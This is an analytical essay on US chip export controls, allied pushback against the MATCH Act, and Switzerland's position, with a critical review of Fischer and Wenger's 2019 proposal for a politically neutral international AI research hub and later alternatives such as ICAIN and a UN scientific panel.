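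Fischer predicted that Washington would keep tightening its controls whoever won the 2024 election, because toughness on China was one of the few things both parties agreed on. She was right until early 2025. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes how the rules of January 2025 extended the chip controls of October 2022. She also expected controls on quantum technology, biotechnology and clean energy. At least the first two followed, on quantum computers in September 2024 and on some biotechnology equipment in January 2025.

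The second Trump administration seemed at first to continue in the same direction. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in its first few months the administration added eighty Chinese companies to the Entity List, tightened the limits on chips, and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories.

Washington then loosened its controls on chips. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 made license reviews more flexible for certain advanced chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and the administration paired it with a tariff. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, calls this a new strategy, meant to preserve America's lead in computing power while its companies win more customers in China. Washington now allows, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200,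 which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. In Fischer's terms, this is much closer to keeping China a generation behind than to freezing it. She did not expect a president of either party to return to the generation-behind approach.

Her forecast fits Congress better. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of stricter chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that three bills are set to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but would not undo the H200 policy.

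For the allies, the most important bill is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It is probably one of the three, since lawmakers have been trying to attach it to the defence bill. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

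Fischer warned that a Republican president, "possibly even Trump", might return to coercing allies. The United States is now doing so, but much of the pressure comes from Congress, with Democratic support. The Dutch reaction is close to the one she described in 2023. The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as reported by Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures unacceptable between partners.

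ASML could bear the loss of sales to China more easily now than in 2023. China accounted for nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, but the company expects only about 20% in 2026, and demand for AI chips has more than doubled its quarterly profit in a year, to €5 billion. The sales at risk are still large, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts them at up to $9 billion. Yet Dutch objections haven't softened, as they should have if they were mainly about revenue. Resentment of American pressure, which Fischer treats as one reason among several, may deserve more weight.

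### Would compensation help?

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, agrees with Fischer that the controls depend on allied suppliers, and adds South Korea's memory chip makers to the list. He argues that Washington should admit that its controls cost some allies more than others, and offset those costs. Fischer's chapter recommends "sticks and carrots" but describes the sticks in much more detail, and Park's proposal makes the carrots more concrete.

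Park's idea makes most sense for a company that loses Chinese sales and can't easily find other buyers. ASML is not in that position, and paying it would not help Dutch exporters in other industries if Beijing chose to punish them, or answer the complaint about sovereignty. Park also points to consistency as a cheaper remedy. He notes that disputes inside the Trump administration over chip sales to China have cast doubt on how serious Washington is. It is hard for Washington to ask ASML to stop repairing old machines in China while Nvidia sells new chips there.

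*Hard Then, Harder Now* is more pessimistic than either of them. It argues that controls tend to spread from a few military technologies to many civilian ones, and that enforcement weakens as they spread. In the 1970s the Pentagon moved from restricting products to restricting the know-how for making them, and drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology. Washington then pressed its allies to copy the wider controls, and later punished foreign companies for violations, which caused crises in its alliances. On this view, even the patient diplomacy Fischer recommends produces a coalition that weakens over time.

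The study is more persuasive about chips than about lithography machines, which are much harder to smuggle. The sellers in the Toshiba affair were willing, so the case doesn't show that such machines are easy to smuggle. It is a good argument for Fischer's position, because it shows what happens when allied governments don't police their own companies.

### Europe's position

Fischer expected Washington to press technologically capable allies harder to pick a side. The EU had been a bystander in the Dutch-American talks, and its two most senior officials seemed to disagree about China. She warned that if the EU did not work out its own position on export controls, some member states might make separate deals with Washington, and the resulting patchwork would affect the others.

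The clearest sign of such a division was a unilateral US measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which exempted 18 countries and territories from its new limits on chip exports. Swissinfo's list of them includes only ten of the EU's 27 members. If the rule had survived, a data centre in Spain could have bought chips freely while one in Portugal could not, even though both countries are in the EU's single market.

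Since then, the Dutch government has done roughly what Fischer advised. Sjoerdsma says it is working closely with Brussels on the MATCH Act, because the bill would affect the whole EU. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support. He has also appeared beside President Macron in Paris to criticise the bill. In a 2022 briefing, which ETH Zurich summarises, Fischer had called France Europe's pioneer in the geopolitics of technology and expected it to keep pushing for European technological sovereignty.

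### Switzerland between two spheres

In *US-China "Tech Decoupling"*, Fischer (2022) discussed what Switzerland, which belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, should do about technological decoupling. This is the partial separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors, including their supply chains and research ties. Fischer argued that it was already under way and that both sides were driving it. China had been trying to reduce its dependence on Western technology since at least 2006, long before Trump's tariffs. She also cited a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that losing the Chinese market could cost the American chip industry up to $124 billion in output and put more than 100,000 jobs at risk.

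She thought it neither desirable nor feasible for Switzerland to join an American or a Chinese technology sphere, or to duplicate supply chains at home. She recommended that the government list strategic technologies, meaning those most important to the country's prosperity, security and values, and check their supply chains for weak points. It should also keep investing in universities and start-ups, and make their staff more alert to attempts to take know-how abroad illegally. She wanted the departments in Bern to cooperate more closely, because the work involves foreign, economic, science and security policy. She returned to the subject in 2023 in a longer study with Foulon and Kamasa.

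The advice not to choose is easy to defend. Fortune (2025) quoted Matthew Goodman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who said of countries caught between the two powers that "they need both". But Switzerland soon learned that others could make that choice for it. In January 2025 it was not among the 18 exempt countries. The decision dismayed the federal institutes of technology, including Fischer's own. Swissinfo reported that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, called it an "own goal" for the United States, since Americans use innovations that Swiss researchers produce. The government later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help with the matter, Swissinfo also reported.

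Neutrality may have been part of the reason, but it can't explain everything, because Poland and Portugal are in NATO and were not exempt either. The episode supports Fischer's call to look for weak points in advance. Advanced AI chips would be near the top of any list of them, and no other country could have replaced the American supply.

Switzerland also takes part in export controls. Baker McKenzie's *Swiss Government Announces Amendment of Dual Use Goods Control Lists* explains that, with the old international regimes blocked, Switzerland and its main trading partners are updating their national lists outside them. This partly makes up for the missing forum that Fischer described in *Silicon Curtain*, because some governments are writing similar rules in parallel even though they have not built a new CoCom. It also moves Switzerland closer to the Western side in practice, even if it says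 it is not choosing a side.

That makes her most ambitious proposal harder to carry out. She wanted Switzerland to become a "tech intermediary" that would start and host joint projects with American and Chinese participants on problems such as food insecurity, water shortages and renewable energy. She thought the country's neutrality, stability and technical strength suited it to the role, but warned that the opportunity would disappear as pressure to take sides increased.

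## Why did Fischer and Wenger want a neutral AI research hub in Switzerland?

Three years earlier, Fischer had worked out a more detailed version of the "tech intermediary" idea that covered only AI. In March 2019 she and Andreas Wenger, the director of the CSS, proposed an international laboratory for basic AI research, hosted by Switzerland and with membership open to every country. They published the plan as a short policy paper in the CSS series *Policy Perspectives* (Fischer and Wenger, 2019). They meant it to start a public debate and did not include a budget.

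### The diagnosis

Large technology companies, mostly American and Chinese, had the computing power, data and money that AI research needs, and they could offer researchers high salaries and interesting problems. Universities and smaller companies were finding it harder to compete. Governments had meanwhile begun to treat AI as a strategic resource. They were paying for research and training, shielding their companies from some foreign investors and considering export controls.

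Fischer and Wenger feared that this combination would make AI less safe. If companies and governments believe that whoever moves first will keep the advantage, they have a reason to use systems that are not yet reliable. They warned of a "race to the bottom" that would lead to accidents and social harm. In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, a shorter version published in Diplomatic Courier in June 2019, they added that machine learning systems still lacked robustness and could fail in ways their designers had not foreseen.

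Countries without leading AI companies also risked depending on a few foreign firms for the technology and on foreign governments for political decisions about it. This concern still holds. Open-weight models now give such countries a way to avoid relying on those firms, but they still need someone to sell them the chips.

### What the hub would do

The hub would mainly do basic research. Fischer and Wenger wanted it to attract the best researchers from anywhere and let them try many approaches, including alternatives to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Neuroscientists and others from outside the field would take part. The hub would also study the risks of AI, both technical failures and effects on society, with help from the humanities and social sciences.

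The hub's researchers would advise the bodies that write norms and best practices for AI, so that a few powerful actors could not dominate the process. The fourth function was to train master's and doctoral students, who would spend part of their studies at the hub and take what they had learned to later employers. Fischer and Wenger also suggested branches in other regions, where local experts would develop applications for local problems.

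They called this science diplomacy, which means using scientific cooperation to improve relations between states and using diplomacy to make that cooperation possible. Their models were the International Space Station and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They thought the approach suited AI because AI researchers already worked across borders and published openly.

Since not every country would join at once, a "coalition of the willing" would probably have to start the hub. Fischer and Wenger insisted that the founders come from several regions, because other countries might not join if the hub looked like one region's attempt to become more competitive. Members would pay according to their economic resources and could contribute in kind. The hub might have the same relationship to the UN as the International Atomic Energy Agency, an autonomous body that reports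 to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The plan is vague about what a member would get for its money. Fischer and Wenger wrote that the hub would make its results available to member states as a collective good, but they also wanted it to cultivate AI as a global good. If the hub publishes everything, a government can read the results for free without joining, but keeping them for members would make the hub another club. Fischer and Wenger's best answer is the shared computing infrastructure, which non-members couldn't use and most countries couldn't build alone.

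### Why Switzerland?

Fischer and Wenger thought Switzerland was politically suited to host the hub because it is neutral, stable and outside the EU, hosts a large part of the UN, and has experience bringing governments, companies and civil society together. It had also made a special effort to keep military research out of CERN. On the practical side, it had two excellent technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, as well as start-ups, global technology companies and a standard of living that might tempt researchers away from Silicon Valley.

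Fischer and Wenger openly said that the hub would benefit Switzerland by advertising it as a place for research, connecting its companies and universities to a better international network, and giving a small trading nation some influence over global norms. This fits awkwardly with their warning about regional competitiveness, since a foreign government might reasonably ask why it should help Switzerland compete with California.

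### The 2021 article

Fischer and Wenger's *Artificial Intelligence, Forward-Looking Governance and the Future of Security* (2021), an article in the *Swiss Political Science Review*, is about how scholars should study AI. They recommend borrowing from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other. They argue that security scholars would then notice processes, everyday practices and unconventional actors they otherwise miss.

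The article was part of a debate on security and technology in Switzerland that also covered drones, predictive policing and spyware. Dunn Cavelty and Hagmann (2021) introduce the debate in *The politics of security and technology in Switzerland*, where they reject the assumption that technology has "linear, independent effects on politics". Under that assumption, AI is a finished product that changes the balance of power. A scholar of science and technology studies (STS) would also ask who built it, for whom, and what they might have built instead.

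Fischer and Wenger introduce two concepts from science and technology studies (STS). One is "the micro-politics of design and development", which concerns the political side of the choices people make while building a system. For example, a team writing software to pick out suspicious travellers at a border has to decide which past cases the software should learn from and how many innocent people it may stop for each smuggler it catches. These choices affect who gets searched, but no parliament votes on them.

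The other concept is "co-production", the idea in STS that technology and social order shape each other as they develop. Border guards might reorganise their patrols around the software's warnings, for example, and the new patrols would then produce the data for the software's next version. It would make little sense to treat either the software or the border force as the sole cause of the changes.

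The authors end with Switzerland to show what these concepts reveal that traditional approaches miss. A scholar who looked only for military power and large AI companies would find little to study there, and might overlook cases like the Cyber-Defence Campus, which the Swiss defence department (VBS) founded in early 2019. (This example comes from *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit und Sicherheitspolitik* (2019), a specialist report that VBS led jointly with the foreign ministry, not from the article's abstract.) The campus brings together officials, university researchers and companies, and its projects include image classification with deep learning. Some decisions about how Switzerland will use AI for security are therefore made in research projects, long before the army buys anything.

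The article gives the hub proposal a better theoretical basis than it had in 2019. If design choices have political effects, it matters who makes them, and a laboratory with people from many countries and disciplines may build different things from a company in California. Fischer and Wenger had already written that the path of AI's development was not predetermined.

But the same concepts make it harder to call the hub "politically neutral". Its staff would have to choose projects, datasets and safety standards, and some members would like those choices more than others would. Swiss neutrality is a position on wars between other states, so a research director couldn't use it to decide whether to work on face recognition.

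### Could the research stay civilian?

Fischer and Wenger point to CERN as a precedent. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A similar convention could keep weapons projects out of an AI hub.

The hub could not have controlled what others did with its results. Particle physics at CERN has few direct military uses, but a better method for training neural networks might help an air force as much as a hospital. Publication at least means that no single army gets an advantage, and since most basic AI research was already public in 2019, the hub would have added little to the danger.

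Training students is harder to defend on these grounds. They would leave the hub with the kind of skills that Fischer's work on export controls treats as hardest to contain, and some would go to companies or institutes that work for their countries' armed forces. Fischer and Wenger present the spread of skills as a benefit, which it is for a country trying to catch up, but a government trying to keep its lead would disagree.

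ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two universities on which the scientific case for Switzerland largely rests, have military ties. VBS, the Swiss defence department, reports that the Cyber-Defence Campus draws on their expertise. Such ties are ordinary for technical universities, and a hub could have separate staff and rules, but a suspicious government would probably ask about them.

### Would rivals trust a Swiss host?

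The American and Chinese governments trust Switzerland as a place to meet. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and negotiated there over tariffs a year later. A laboratory would need much more trust than a meeting, because governments would have to let their researchers work side by side for years on technology that each side considers important to its security.

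Swiss neutrality is also less convincing than it was in March 2019. Two months after the proposal appeared, Switzerland joined the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia, partly to strengthen cooperation with NATO states, according to VBS. In 2022 it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, and Moscow stopped accepting it as neutral. CERN, the model for the hub, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, so the hub probably couldn't keep both sides of a serious conflict together either.

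Fischer has acknowledged part of the problem. In Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, from early 2023, she said that cooperation was becoming more difficult as competition increased, and gave the American chip controls as evidence. She still considered Switzerland a credible host for AI research and governance, for much the same reasons as before. Her 2019 article on export controls had also supported US-China cooperation on AI safety. A hub limited to safety might be easier for both governments to accept than one that also tries to advance AI in general.

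### Who would pay for the computing power?

Fischer and Wenger proposed that members fund the hub jointly. Joint funding is reasonable in principle, but the amount matters a great deal because Fischer and Wenger wanted the hub to be globally competitive, which has become enormously more expensive since 2019.

Switzerland has a respectable base for AI research. Cyber Valley's *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI* describes the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 graphics processors and supports a national research programme run by ETH Zurich and EPFL. In 2025 the two universities and the supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, a fully open language model. Apertus was impressive for a public project but well behind the best commercial models. The Swiss Science Council (2026), which advises the government on research, finds that the country's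 academic computing resources will not be sufficient for the growth of AI research, and recommends a national strategy with long-term funding. Switzerland is unlikely to pay for most of an international laboratory when it still has to secure enough computing power for its own universities.

Lab42, a small private project that opened in Davos in 2022, also promised politically neutral AI, but without that kind of money. Swissinfo reports that it had a dozen researchers and relied on donations, including some from cantons and banks. It organised competitions around ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI systems then scored only about 20%. Its founder wanted to understand human intelligence, and contrasted this with the "brute force" of American and Chinese laboratories. In December 2024 an OpenAI model used a great deal of computing power to score over 75% on a version of the test.

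Money alone would not have been enough, because the chips come from American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have limited Switzerland, which had no exemption, to roughly 50,000 advanced processors over about three years. That is several times the number in the Alps supercomputer and would have been enough for a hub of ordinary academic size, but not for one trying to match the leading companies, some of which already had more than that in a single data centre.

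A hub with Chinese members would have a more lasting problem, because Chinese researchers could use chips in Switzerland that American export controls are meant to keep from China. In 2019, Fischer and Wenger mentioned export controls as a sign of growing rivalry, but they didn't discuss how these controls might affect the hub's supply of chips.

### What the Swiss government took from it

The government used the proposal's reasoning but ignored its main recommendation. In 2019 an interdepartmental working group prepared a report on AI for the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet. SBFI, the state secretariat for education, research and innovation, published it as *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*. Several project groups wrote specialist reports for it, and the group on security commissioned a still unpublished study from the CSS. VBS lists the three publications the study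 drew on, including the hub paper and Fischer's 2018 briefing on China.

Fischer and Wenger clearly influenced the security group's report. It repeats, almost word for word, their point that states increasingly regard AI as a strategic resource and try to influence its development and spread. It also cites the hub paper in a footnote to a passage on science diplomacy, which it calls a potentially promising instrument and an opportunity for Switzerland because of the country's credibility and high technological standards. But the report never proposes an international laboratory. Its own ideas include a national facility for testing AI and a bigger role for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy as a place for discussion.

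Another project group came closer to the subject but also left out the hub. SBFI's *Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) recommends making Geneva a centre for the global governance of AI, and warns that other countries want the same role. It also notes that Swiss research policy mostly sets good general conditions and lets researchers choose their own topics. A large laboratory with a government mission would have departed from that tradition, which may be one reason the officials preferred conferences and forums.

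### ICAIN

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) most closely resembles the hub among the bodies Switzerland has helped to create. The Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched it in Davos in January 2024. Their founding partners were the Finnish computing centre CSC, the European research network ELLIS and Data Science Africa, which trains African researchers. No American or Chinese institution was among them.

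CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network* describes the purpose of the network (ICAIN) as using AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and making the technology accessible worldwide. To do this, ICAIN connects scientists with supercomputing centres. It began with pilot projects, including one to improve weather prediction. It is unclear how far it had moved beyond the pilots by late 2026.

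| Function of the 2019 hub | ICAIN |
|---|---|
| Workplace for top researchers | No central laboratory; connects existing institutions |
| Platform for studying risks | Safety is one of its aims, but the weather pilot is an application |
| Source of norms and best practices | Not a main purpose |
| Training centre | Promotes education through its partners, without a campus of its own |

ICAIN therefore resembles the regional branches in Fischer and Wenger's plan more than the hub. It shares their concern about countries that lack computing power, and it is much cheaper because the computers already exist. It does little about the rivalry between the United States and China, which was half of the problem they identified. No available source says that ICAIN grew out of their proposal. Both have links to ETH Zurich, so ICAIN's founders may well have known the paper, but Fischer and Wenger pointed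 out that the idea of an international AI platform was already circulating in 2019.

Switzerland's official position has moved towards this more modest role. The government article *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (About Switzerland, 2026) uses "hub" to mean the country's universities, supercomputers and international organisations taken together. Switzerland will host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) advises Switzerland to aim for a few practical results that other countries can reuse, because its advantage is "trusted convening" rather than scale.

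### Two alternatives

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe and cost about 35 billion euros over three years. CERN itself runs on less than two billion Swiss francs a year. The think tank's figure is much more realistic for a laboratory that hopes to compete with the leading companies, and Fischer and Wenger made a large omission by not giving a figure for their own proposal.

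The two plans also have different aims. The Centre for Future Generations wants to make Europe less dependent on others and help its companies innovate, so European governments have a clear reason to pay. But Fischer and Wenger thought a regional project like this would put other countries off. Researchers were also already divided in 2020 over whether AI needs a central laboratory. The European Commission was considering one, and some researchers doubted that a single organisation could handle all the challenges, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). AI researchers can use computers in several places, as ICAIN does, whereas physicists have to share an accelerator because they can't divide it between countries.

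In October 2019, the Swiss think tank foraus published *Making Sense of AI*, which recommended a far cheaper alternative to the hub, a scientific panel within the UN. The panel would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research but does none of its own. Governments would nominate the scientists, who would form three working groups and report regularly. The panel could do part of the hub's work on risks and give governments a common basis for norms, but it would not train students or give anyone access to a supercomputer.

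The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Unlike in the foraus plan, its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, but the basic task of assessing research for governments is the same. The panel needs no advanced chips, and no country has to share unpublished work with a rival.
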